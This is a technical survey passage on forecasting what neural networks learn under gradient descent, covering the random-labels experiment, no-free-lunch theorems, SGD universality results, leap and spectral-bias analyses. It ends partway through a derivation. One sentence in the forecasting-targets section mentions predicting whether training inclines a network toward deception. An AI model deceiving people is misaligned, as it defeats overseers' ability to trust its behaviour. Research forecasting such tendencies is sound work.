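# Predicting what gradient descent will learn: regularities, forecasts and their limits

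## What a forecast of a training run is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A program sets these numbers by starting from random values and changing them a little at a time until the network's outputs agree with a large collection of examples. A training run is one execution of that program, from the random start to the finished network. For the largest language models, a run can use thousands of processors for months.

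A forecast of a training run is a claim about the finished network, or about the course of its training, made before the outcome is known. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the task as predicting a property of the model from its training setup, during the run or, preferably, before it starts. Laboratories use such forecasts to plan runs and to notice early when one is going wrong. People concerned with AI safety would like to go further and predict how a system will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

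### One step of training

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run by four components: the architecture (the form of the function), the data, the task, and the learning rule. The task is expressed as a number, the loss, which is large when the network does badly on the data. The goal of training is to reduce the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average surprise at the next token (a word or a piece of one). If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of one half, the surprise is −ln(1/2), or about 0.69. If it gave that token a probability of one tenth, the surprise is about 2.30.

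The usual learning rule is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists for each parameter how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter grew. SGD moves every parameter the opposite way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the parameters after t steps, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that the engineer chooses before training. Settings chosen this way are called hyperparameters.

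A network with one parameter, w, shows the arithmetic. Its output is w·x, its only training example has input 2 and correct output 6, and its loss is the squared error. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16, and the gradient is 2 · (2 − 6) · 2 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to w = 5.8, and the loss would nearly double to 31.36.

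SGD is called "stochastic" because it estimates the gradient at each step from a few randomly drawn examples. Computing the gradient over every example would take too long. Most developers of large models use variants such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter separately, and the name SGD loosely covers these too. A number called the random seed fixes the random elements of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

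Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a training run, and that the equation of motion is known. They attribute the difficulty of prediction to complexity, since a great many parameters interact nonlinearly with data that nobody can characterise simply. Repeating all the steps with the same seed will produce the same network, apart from small numerical differences, but a useful forecast has to take less work than repeating the run.

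### What the examples leave open

In the one-parameter case only w = 3 fits, but real networks have many more parameters, and with even two, many different weights can fit the training data. A model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on a single example with inputs (1, 1) and correct output 2, fits perfectly whenever its weights add up to 2, as do (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (50, −48). On the new input (1, 0), these four pairs give 1, 2, 0 and 50. The training data therefore do not determine the learned function, and the training loss can't be used to choose between these pairs because it is zero for all of them.

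SGD nevertheless ends at one particular solution. Both weights have the same gradient here, so they move by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), they end at (1, 1), and starting from (1, −1), they end at (2, 0). Both runs use the same data and learning rule, so only the starting point changes the answer on the new input.

A training process's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well. Quintin, reviewing sixteen papers on the subject for LessWrong, writes that when the data underspecify the model, the inductive biases determine how it generalises beyond them. The architecture and the optimiser both contribute to the bias. Even SGD's use of discrete steps, rather than a continuous path, biases the result in a systematic way.

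### The random-labels experiment

For a long time, the standard explanation of why a trained model works on new examples used capacity, meaning how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary data, rather than this tie-breaking. Statistical learning theory guarantees that if the class has low enough capacity for the amount of data, the error on the training examples will probably be close to the error on new ones. Large networks looked like an exception, since they often have more weights than training examples. A natural way to keep the explanation was to suppose that SGD reaches only a small and inflexible part of what the architecture could express.

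Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested that idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labeled a truck. Nothing a network learns from such labels could help it classify new pictures. They trained ordinary image networks on both the original and the randomized data, with the same hyperparameters.

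| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

The networks fitted the random labels essentially perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Test accuracy fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing. On ImageNet, with over a million images in a thousand classes, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Networks still fitted the training data when the images were replaced with noise.

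*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that low capacity cannot explain why these networks generalise on true labels, even if capacity covers only the functions SGD can reach. The same networks also fit fifty thousand arbitrary labels, from which nothing generalises. If SGD could reach only an inflexible set of functions, none of them would have fitted those labels, and the failure would have shown up as training error.

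Regularization, which deliberately restrains how a network fits its training data, explains little of the network's accuracy on new images. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on test images with two common regularizers (random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights) and 85.75% without them. That 3.3-point improvement is small compared with the difference between 85.75% and the 10% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is roughly 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in their networks.

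None of this refutes statistical learning theory, whose theorems guarantee good generalisation under certain conditions and do not rule it out elsewhere. Very many functions fit the training data, but only some of them generalise, so the result depends on which one SGD finds for that data.

### No free lunch

The data matter as much as the bias, and the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, make this precise. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tasted six of the eight. There are four possible combinations of tasty and not tasty for the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one case, one kind in two cases, and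 neither kind in one case, so its average error over the four is one half. This holds for every learning method, including one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

The average gives equal weight to every conceivable world, and much of the dispute over these theorems is about that choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that weighting all cases equally in effect assumes that learning is impossible, so the popular conclusion that all algorithms are equally good does not follow. David Wolpert, who proved the first of the theorems, does not defend equal weights either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he argues that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it is actually used on.

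Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that even a broad assumption about that distribution is useful. If the problems of interest have structure, meaning that a short description can compress them, a single bias toward compressible answers can succeed across all of them. Sterkenburg and colleagues are more cautious. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual function to its performance on new data. In their view, the claim that simple functions generalise is a substantive claim about the data and is no safer for being stated in terms of simplicity.

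A forecaster doesn't need to settle that argument. Both sides agree that generalisation depends on structure in the data, so a prediction of what a network will learn has to take account of the data as well as the algorithm. Predicting the next run from earlier ones is also induction, like the network's own learning, and it works only to the extent that the next run resembles them. Worst-case theorems are of limited help here, including the universality results, which show that some specially built network trained by SGD can match any efficient learning algorithm. Simon and colleagues accordingly see the emerging theory of deep learning as putting accurate predictions of average behaviour ahead of rigorous worst-case bounds.

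### What makes a forecast testable

A testable forecast names a quantity and a way to measure it, such as the loss on a fixed set of texts after the last step. "The next model will be much better at reasoning" is too vague to test, because almost any outcome could fulfil it. A forecast should also specify whether it concerns one particular run or the average over many seeds. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who average over seeds have decided, often without saying so, that the differences between seeds are noise.

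A forecast also depends on what information the forecaster had. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 682 real training runs. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and must predict the rest of the curve. Predicting the whole curve before the run starts is a different task, and a score on one task is no evidence about performance on the other.

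The date matters because knowledge of the outcome can easily slip into a forecast made afterwards. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) provides a good example of a dated forecast. The open project Marin was training a language model of about 535 billion parameters in public. On 25 August 2026, with 3.84% of the training done, Li and Liu froze a forecast of the model's later losses, using five measurements from the run so far and the records of four smaller runs. They admit that they settled the scoring rules only after two of the later measurements had arrived, so the test as a whole was not fixed in advance. Zhao and colleagues worked with existing logs, and for their main test sets they froze the choice of runs before evaluating any forecaster. This prevented them from picking flattering cases, but a language model acting as forecaster may still have seen a public run's outcome in its own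 training data.

A forecast also needs a stated margin of error. Li and Liu gave a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Zhao and colleagues ask for a low, a middle and a high estimate at each of eight later points in the run. The true value should fall below the low estimate only 10% of the time and above the high estimate only 10% of the time. Both the width of an interval and how often it contains the true value matter, because an interval can be too wide to be useful or too narrow to be right.

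Even a small error may be unimpressive if the quantity hardly changes, so a forecast also has to beat a simple baseline. Zhao and colleagues use the last observed value, repeated, as their baseline. To get a skill score, they divide the forecast's average error by the baseline's and subtract the ratio from 1. If repeating the last value misses by 0.20 on average and the forecast misses by 0.05, the skill score for that run is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. They combine the ratios from many runs with a geometric mean, so that one score can cover losses and rewards on different scales. Li and Liu chose a stronger baseline, Marin's own scaling law, which its makers had fitted to the same four smaller runs. The comparison is not quite even, because only the forecast used the five measurements from the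 large run.

The last criterion is how much compute the forecast uses compared with the run itself. The model card of Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a preregistered forecast of the final loss of a run that took 10²³ arithmetic operations. The forecast used 300 times less compute, or about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. A forecast that requires observing the first fifth of a run can't be made until a fifth of the run's compute has been used.

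A forecast can meet all these conditions without explaining anything. As Biderman and colleagues note, one could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it. Such a curve may work well for planning. But if the next run differs from past ones in a way the curve does not include, the forecaster needs to know why the curve held to judge whether it still applies.

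### What there is to forecast

The things one might want to know about a run differ greatly in how hard they are to predict. Roughly from easiest to hardest:

1. The final loss. This is a single number, averaged over a great deal of text much like the training data, so the accidents of individual examples largely cancel.
2. The order of learning, meaning which parts of the task the network masters early and which late. Here the forecaster has to break the average up and put a time on the pieces.
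3. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of skills such as arithmetic or programming. The network was not trained to raise these scores directly, and a steady fall in the loss need not become a steady rise in the score.
4. Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, or out-of-distribution behaviour. Two networks with the same loss can part ways here, as the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) did on the input (1, 0).
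5. Learned goals, in the sense of outcomes that a system's behaviour consistently pursues, including in new situations.

Biderman and colleagues similarly regard forecasting the loss as routine, and forecasting capabilities, biases and safety-relevant behaviour as the open challenge. For a network's goals, it is hard even to say what quantity to forecast. The mathematical theory of inductive bias lets us rank functions by how rapidly they vary, and so by how easily a network will learn them. Quintin remarks that nobody knows how to rank the same functions by how much learning them inclines a network toward deception, or toward a preference such as liking geese.

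## What the universality theorems rule out and what they leave open

The most useful forecasting method would be a program that takes any network, dataset and settings, and predicts the trained network's behaviour using a small fraction of the compute needed to train it. A theorem from 2020 is the main reason to doubt that such a program can exist. The theorem concerns networks that nobody would build for ordinary use, so judging how far its consequences reach takes some care.

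### The theorem

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, asked whether SGD can learn everything that an efficient algorithm can learn. Each input is a string of n bits with a one-bit label. A target function F is drawn at random from a known distribution, and the learner receives examples (X, F(X)), where the inputs X also come from a fixed distribution. The learner's accuracy is its probability of labelling a new input correctly, averaged over the draws of F and X. An algorithm is efficient if its running time and number of examples are polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

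Abbe and Sandon proved that if some efficient algorithm learns the distribution with accuracy α, then there is a network of polynomial size, with particular initial weights and a particular learning rate, that SGD trains to accuracy α − o(1) in a polynomial number of steps. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows. Each step uses one example, and each input carries two extra random bits that the network uses as a source of randomness.

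Researchers already knew that a polynomial-size network can express any efficiently computable function. They also knew that finding the best weights is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. The new result is that SGD can reach good weights from a suitable initialization whenever efficient learning is possible.

The initial weights do not depend on which function is drawn from the distribution, so they do not encode the answer. They may depend on the distribution itself, but Abbe and Sandon removed most of that dependence. For any exponent c, they describe a single network that learns every distribution learnable with n^c examples and n^c time per example. The network trains every algorithm with a description of at most log log n bits, tests them all on fresh examples and keeps the most accurate. Any fixed algorithm's description fits within this limit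 once n is large enough.

### How gradient updates can run a program

The proof builds a network that works as a computer. During training, some of its weights must stay fixed to keep the computation intact, and others must change on command to serve as memory.

The fixed part depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its summed input. Abbe and Sandon chose one that equals 2 for every input above 3/2, −2 for every input below −3/2, and x³ between −1 and 1. In their construction, 2 stands for true and −2 for false. A unit that adds two such values and then subtracts 2 computes AND. Two trues give 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, while the other combinations give −2 or −6, both of which the activation function turns into −2. Adding 2 instead of subtracting it gives OR, and a weight of −1 gives NOT. Circuits of these gates can perform any efficient computation. The summed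 input to a gate is always at least 2 in absolute value, where the activation function is flat, so the gradient for the weights leading into the gate is zero and SGD never changes them.

In the memory part, the sign of a particular weight stores one bit. The gates drive control units that can block the path from this weight to the network's output. While the path is blocked, the gradient is zero, so the bit doesn't change. When the path is open and the output is wrong, SGD changes the weight. Abbe and Sandon set the learning rate so high that the step overshoots and multiplies the weight by exactly −1, which flips the bit.

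When the output is correct, the loss is at its minimum, every gradient is zero, and the network can't write anything to memory. If it stored only the examples it happened to get wrong, it would learn from a skewed sample. During the learning phase, the network therefore treats one of the random input bits as a guess at the label and outputs the opposite. Half the time the guess is right, so the output is wrong and the example goes into memory. The stored examples have the same distribution as the full set, and the network needs about twice as many examples as the original algorithm.

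Abbe and Sandon illustrate this with parity functions. The input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the numbers at certain hidden positions. An algorithm can learn such a function with linear algebra, by storing examples until every new input is a combination of stored ones and then combining the stored labels in the same way. For n = 100, the network that emulates this algorithm needs 10,100 bits of memory for the examples, plus a small counter, and processes about 200 examples before it is ready to label new inputs.

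Nobody would use Abbe and Sandon's construction in practice. The version they prove has at least 10⁷⁹ memory components, although they note that another activation function would reduce that minimum to around 1,000. They also point out that running the algorithm directly is much more efficient. They think the theorem matters because it shows that nobody can prove a limitation of deep learning without further assumptions about the network or how it is trained.

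### Parities and averaged gradients

One such assumption is that each step uses the gradient averaged over all the data, with a little noise added. Abbe and Sandon showed that this form of gradient descent is not universal. Their measure of difficulty is cross-predictability:

CP = E_{F,F′} [ (E_X F(X) F′(X))² ]

F and F′ are functions with values +1 and −1, drawn independently from the distribution. The inner average is their correlation, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. A low CP means a typical function from the distribution is almost useless for predicting another.

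For parities of exactly k positions out of n (also called monomials of degree k), with all inputs equally likely, CP is the probability of drawing the same parity twice. This is because a parity correlates perfectly with itself, while the product of two different parities averages to zero. For example, the product of x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ is x₂x₃, because x₁² is always 1, and x₂x₃ averages to zero. CP is therefore 1/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions from n. With n = 100, CP is 1/4,950 for k = 2 and about 1/(1.7 × 10¹³) for k = 10.

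Gradient descent works by finding small changes to the network that increase its correlation with the labels. If the target is one of 1.7 × 10¹³ mutually uncorrelated functions, anything the network computes is nearly uncorrelated with almost all of them. The averaged gradient then looks almost the same as it would with random labels, and a small amount of noise hides the difference. Abbe and Sandon's bound makes this precise:

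accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + CP)^(1/4)

Here σ is the size of the noise, m is the number of examples in each average, and J is the total movement the gradients would cause in a run on random labels. For very large m, the last factor is about 0.12 for k = 2 and 0.0005 for k = 10. If k keeps growing with n, the factor shrinks faster than any polynomial, and no polynomial-size run can compensate. Noisy full gradient descent can therefore learn random parities of degree k efficiently only if k stays bounded. With m = 1 the factor is at least 1 and the bound rules nothing out, which is consistent with SGD learning parities from single examples.

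Ordinary networks fail on parities too. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, generated images of a 13 × 13 grid in which each square was black with probability one half, and labelled each image by whether its number of black squares was even. They trained a network with three hidden layers and random initial weights on 1,000 images. It fitted the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Linear algebra could have found the rule from only slightly more than 169 images.

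Abbe and Sandon believe, but do not prove, that natural images and sounds are not like this. Their example is a photograph, where the objects correlate with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. The output of a random network probably correlates slightly with the colour of that pixel, and gradient descent could amplify this correlation.

### Batch size and precision

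Developers usually average gradients over a batch of examples, which falls between the single examples used in the universality theorem and the full average. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found that the result depends on how precisely the computer calculates the gradient. In their model, each step averages over b fresh examples, limits each entry of the gradient to between −1 and 1, and rounds it to a multiple of ρ.

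If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can again simulate any learning algorithm that works from examples. If bρ² exceeds a constant times a logarithmic term, SGD is no more powerful than a statistical-query learner, which receives only approximate averages over the data and provably cannot learn parities efficiently.

The first threshold arises because one example in a batch of b contributes about 1/b to an average. If the rounding is finer than that, an algorithm can recover individual examples from averages. The procedure in the proof measures what fraction of a batch begins with a given string of bits. The true fraction is a multiple of 1/b, so rounding to the nearest multiple gives it exactly. The procedure then lengthens the string and repeats the measurement on a fresh batch until exactly one example matches. It can then read off that example's remaining bits. Recovering one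 complete example takes a number of rounds proportional to n on average. The network can then pass the example to the algorithm it is emulating.

The required precision grows slowly with batch size, from 14 bits for a batch of 1,024 to 23 bits for a batch of a million. With only 8 bits, where ρ = 1/256, the universality result covers batches of fewer than 32 examples. The opposite result applies only to batches larger than 65,536 times a constant and a logarithmic factor, and neither result covers the range between. Abbe and colleagues also proved that gradient descent that reuses the same m examples at every step is universal when ρ is below 1/(8m). Averaging therefore prevents universality only when the arithmetic is also coarse.

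### The cost of a general forecaster

None of these theorems is about forecasting, but they support an argument about what a forecast must cost. Its steps do not all have the same standing:

1. SGD on a suitable network can carry out any efficient learning algorithm. Abbe and Sandon proved this.
2. The algorithm may ignore its examples and spend the training steps running an unrelated program. Suppose the task is trivial, such as copying the first input bit. The algorithm could do the task correctly if the program's answer is 1 and incorrectly if it is 0, so that the final loss depends on the answer. This is an inference, but an easy one, since the construction accepts any efficient rule for updating the memory.
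3. A forecaster that was right about every network would therefore reveal the answer of every such program. One would write a short script that specifies the network and give it to the forecaster. This is also an inference.
4. Some problems that a program can solve in t steps are impossible to solve in substantially fewer. This is the time hierarchy theorem, a classical result of complexity theory, and it is proved.
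5. A forecaster that is always right therefore can't be much cheaper than training in general. This is the conclusion of the previous steps, and how much cheaper is "much" depends on the details of the emulation.

The emulating network is slower than the program it runs, because SGD evaluates the whole network at every step even when the program uses only a few bits of memory. A program that runs for t steps might need t bits of memory, in which case the training run takes something like t² operations. The time hierarchy theorem rules out a forecast that takes far fewer than t operations, but t is only the square root of the training run's total. So the argument excludes exponential savings but allows very large ones. It doesn't apply to constant factors, such as the 300-fold saving in Marin's forecast.

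The argument also applies only to forecasting methods that are right about every network. The theorem does not rule out a method that fails on networks built to emulate computers but works on the networks people actually train, and such a method would be satisfactory.

### Random initial weights

Developers normally start from random weights, which contain no gates or memory. In *On the non-universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) used symmetry to prove that universality fails for many networks that start this way. In a fully connected network, every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. If the initial weights of such a network are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, reordering the input positions in the same way in all the examples, or flipping the sign of some positions, does not change the chance of successful training, because the distribution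 of the initial weights is the same for every position and either sign.

A network that can learn a function f can therefore also learn every function that results from changing f in these ways. If these functions are so varied that no single function correlates with most of them, noisy gradient descent can't learn them all efficiently, so it can't learn f efficiently either.

For SGD with single examples, Abbe and Boix-Adserà consider the sum of the inputs modulo 8, where each input is +1 or −1. This function can be computed in one line of code. But because of the sign symmetry, a network that learned it from noisy labels could also learn the same sum with any hidden pattern of plus and minus signs in front of the inputs. Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that this would solve the problem of learning parities from noisy labels, which cryptographers assume is hard. If that assumption holds, SGD cannot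 learn the sum modulo 8 from Gaussian initial weights in polynomial time.

Such networks cannot run every learning algorithm, so the first premise of the argument that forecasting takes a lot of computation does not hold for them. Forecasting them may still take a lot of computation, but some failures can be forecast firmly, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà give a complete criterion for one class of networks. A fully connected network trained by noisy gradient descent on inputs of +1 and −1, with symmetric random weights, can do noticeably better than always outputting zero only if part of the target is a product of very few inputs or of nearly all of them. Two layers are enough whenever this is possible, so extra depth does not help.

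The symmetry disappears once training is under way. These proofs do not cover training an existing language model further, because its starting weights already reflect what it learned before.

### Staircases and leaps

A forecaster also wants to know what an ordinary network will learn and how long it will take. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, give a way to calculate this from the target function alone. The input has d entries, and the target depends on only a few of them, z₁, z₂ and so on, whose positions the learner does not know. Two targets show the idea, with entries that are +1 or −1 at random:

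- the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- the single product z₁z₂z₃z₄

Both functions depend on the same four entries of the input. A kernel method, which fits a linear model to features fixed in advance, needs on the order of d⁴ examples to learn either one. SGD on a neural network learns the staircase far more quickly.

At the start of training, the gradient's correlation with a product of k relevant entries is around d^(−(k−1)/2). For z₁ alone, the correlation does not shrink as d grows, so SGD soon increases the weights on z₁. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ has only one unknown factor left, and z₂ becomes as easy to find as z₁ was. The same then happens with z₃ and z₄, and the whole process takes about d steps. For the single product, the initial correlation is around d^(−3/2), or 1/1,000 when d = 100. There are no easier terms to start from, so SGD has to find all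 four entries at once, which takes about d³ steps. When d = 100, the staircase takes roughly 100 steps and the product takes a million, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The general measure is the leap, which is defined for a target written as a sum of products. In any ordering of the products, each product adds some number of entries that have not appeared in an earlier one. The leap is the largest of these numbers, in the ordering that makes the largest as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps to learn, or about d steps if L is 1.

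Adding the term z₁z₂ to the single product lowers its leap from 4 to 2 and the predicted training time from about d³ to about d. How long a network takes to learn a complicated pattern therefore depends on which simpler patterns the same data contain. A forecaster who looked only at the most complicated part of the task would greatly overestimate the training time.

In a simulation with d = 100 and 300 units, they trained a network on z₁ plus the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 relevant entries. These four terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new entries, and they took roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps to learn. The test error stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly as the network learned the terms one after another.

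Extrapolating the loss curve from the middle of a flat period would wrongly predict no further progress. Looking at the weights may not help either. For a single product, Abbe and colleagues proved that if first-layer training stops somewhat too early and the network is narrow enough, no choice of second-layer weights can come close to the target. If the target is known, the leap gives the approximate timing without any training.

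The conjecture is only partly proved. In a 2022 paper, the same three authors showed that the targets very wide two-layer networks can learn in about d steps are, with rare exceptions, those with leap 1. Abbe and Boix-Adserà then showed that noisy gradient descent needs this property in a much broader class of networks. For larger leaps, the 2023 proof covers two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, trained one layer at a time with an added step that keeps the weights bounded. It also assumes a fresh example at every step.

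The bigger obstacle to forecasting with the leap is that it requires writing the target as a polynomial in a few independent inputs. Nobody can do that for next-token prediction on ordinary text, so the leap gives no estimate of how long a language model will take to train.

### Learning programs from short examples

Some recent experiments fall between the hand-built computer and the ordinary random network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes using gradients to train controllers, which choose the next action at each step of a program. After training on inputs of at most 5 symbols, two kinds of controller chose every action correctly on inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest tested, including for programs that were not in the training set. The test supplied the correct earlier actions at each step, so mistakes could not build up.

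The training data did not force this outcome. For binary arithmetic, the paper constructs false solutions that match the correct procedure on every input of up to 3 or 5 digits but stop too early on longer ones. These are only slightly bigger than the correct solutions, with 14 internal states against 11 and 38 against 32. Even so, five of the six configurations in each of the larger sets of runs reached the maximum test length.

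The universality theorem gives no reason to expect this result, since a system that can run programs could also have settled on a false solution. The result applies to the particular parametrisation and initial weights in the experiments. One configuration in six fell short, so a forecast for a similar run would have to be a probability based on earlier runs.

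## Predicting which parts of a function are learned first

The leap gives the order of learning only for a target written as a polynomial in a few independent inputs. For a curve or an image, it is more natural to divide the target by frequency. A function on an interval is a sum of sine waves, with slow waves making up the broad shape and fast ones the fine detail. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14. The network fitted the slower wave after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and the whole function only after about 22,000.

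Neural networks tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias. For very wide networks, a short calculation gives the order in which these parts are learned and their relative timing.

### The linearised case

Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Write r_j for the error on training example j, and ∇f(x_j) for the gradient of the network's output on that example with respect to the parameters. A step of gradient descent on the full dataset changes the parameters by −η Σ_j r_j ∇f(x_j). If the step is small, the error on example i becomes

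r_i(t+1) = r_i(t) − η Σ_j K_ij r_j(t), where K_ij = ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x_j)

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry K_ij measures how much a correction on example j also moves the output on example i. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that in fully connected networks with a smooth activation function, K approaches a fixed matrix as the layers get wider and, in the limit of infinite width, stays constant throughout training. The errors therefore follow a linear equation, even though the network is a nonlinear function of its input.

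The eigenvectors of K are patterns of error across the examples that K only rescales, each by its own factor, the eigenvalue λ_k. These patterns are the modes. Each step multiplies the error in mode k by 1 − ηλ_k, so after t steps

error_k(t) ≈ error_k(0) · exp(−ηλ_k t)

Two training examples can show the effect. If their inputs are similar, their gradients are too, and K might have 0.505 on the diagonal and 0.495 off it. Its two modes are an equal error on both examples, with λ = 1, and an opposite error on the two, with λ = 0.01. With η = 0.1, the equal error falls to 1% of its starting value in about 46 steps, and the opposite error in about 4,600. If the correct outputs are 5 and 3 and the network starts at zero, its outputs after 46 steps are about 4.0 and 3.9. Their average is close to the correct value of 4, but they differ by only about 0.1 instead of 2.

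A high-frequency function has different values on neighbouring inputs, so learning it means learning many such differences. This causes spectral bias in the linearised case.

### How learning time grows with frequency

If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the modes are sines and cosines. Basri and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of these modes for a wide two-layer network with the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The eigenvalue for frequency k shrinks as 1/k², so the learning time should grow as k². On a sphere in three dimensions, the learning time should grow roughly as k³, and the exponent rises with each added dimension.

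To test this, they trained networks on targets with a single frequency and counted the epochs until the error fell to 5% of its initial value.

| Inputs | Network | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Two layers | 2 | 1.94 |
| Circle | Five hidden layers | 2 | 1.94 |
| Circle | Ten hidden layers, with skip connections | 2 | 2.11 |
| Sphere | Two layers | 3 | 2.87 |
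| Sphere | Ten hidden layers, with skip connections | 3 | 3.13 |

The predictions agree well with the measurements, even for deep networks that the calculation did not cover. But Basri and colleagues multiplied each predicted curve by a constant to fit the measurements, so they predicted only the ratios between learning times. To predict the times themselves, a forecaster would have to time at least one frequency first. For frequencies 4 and 14, the rule gives a ratio of about 12, while the ratio in the run with two waves was 440. That run does not test the rule, because one of its times is for a single component and the other is for the whole function.

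The calculation also implies an exception to the rule that low frequencies are learned first. If the units have no bias terms (constants added to their inputs), the eigenvalues of all odd frequencies from 3 upwards are zero, so a two-layer network of this kind should learn frequency 4 but never frequency 3. In the experiment on the circle, the network learned the even frequencies, but 1,800 iterations of training did not significantly change the error on the odd ones.

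### Sums of sine waves and noisy digits

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, tested the order in which an ordinary deep network learns frequencies. The target was a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units for 80,000 steps, using Adam on the full dataset to avoid sampling noise. Every 100 steps they took the Fourier transform of the network's output to measure the amplitude of each wave, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

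The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. With those amplitudes, the fastest wave contributed 100 times as much to the initial squared error as the slowest, so the network wasn't simply fitting the largest component first.

They also looked for the bias in MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained the network to tell two digits apart, but added noise to the labels in the form of a wave that varied with the overall magnitude of the image. Low-frequency noise worsened the network's performance on clean validation labels. High-frequency noise hardly affected its best performance, because the network learned to distinguish the digits before it fitted the noise. The validation loss dipped early and then rose while the training loss kept falling.

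If the noise in a dataset varies faster than the signal, a forecaster can expect such a dip and plan to stop training there. Basri and colleagues saw the same pattern after changing half of the MNIST labels at random. Accuracy on clean test data rose sharply, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels.

### Modes that appear suddenly

In the linearised case, the error in every mode starts to fall at the first step, and only the rate differs. Many real loss curves instead have long flat periods and sudden drops, as the curves for staircase functions do. The simplest model with this behaviour is the deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no activation function. Its output is a linear function of its input but depends on products of weights from different layers, so training is not linear.

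Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case with one hidden layer. They assumed that the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Training then depends only on the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a strength s, the singular value. Let u be the strength that the network has learned so far, which is the product of a weight into the hidden layer and a weight out of it. If the initial weights are small, equal in the two layers and aligned with the modes, each mode develops independently:

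du/dt = 2ηu(s − u)

The factor u is there because the gradient for the weight in one layer is proportional to the weight in the other. While both are tiny, almost nothing happens. As they grow, learning speeds up, and it stops when u reaches s. The time to get from u₀ to u is

t = (1/2ηs) · ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]

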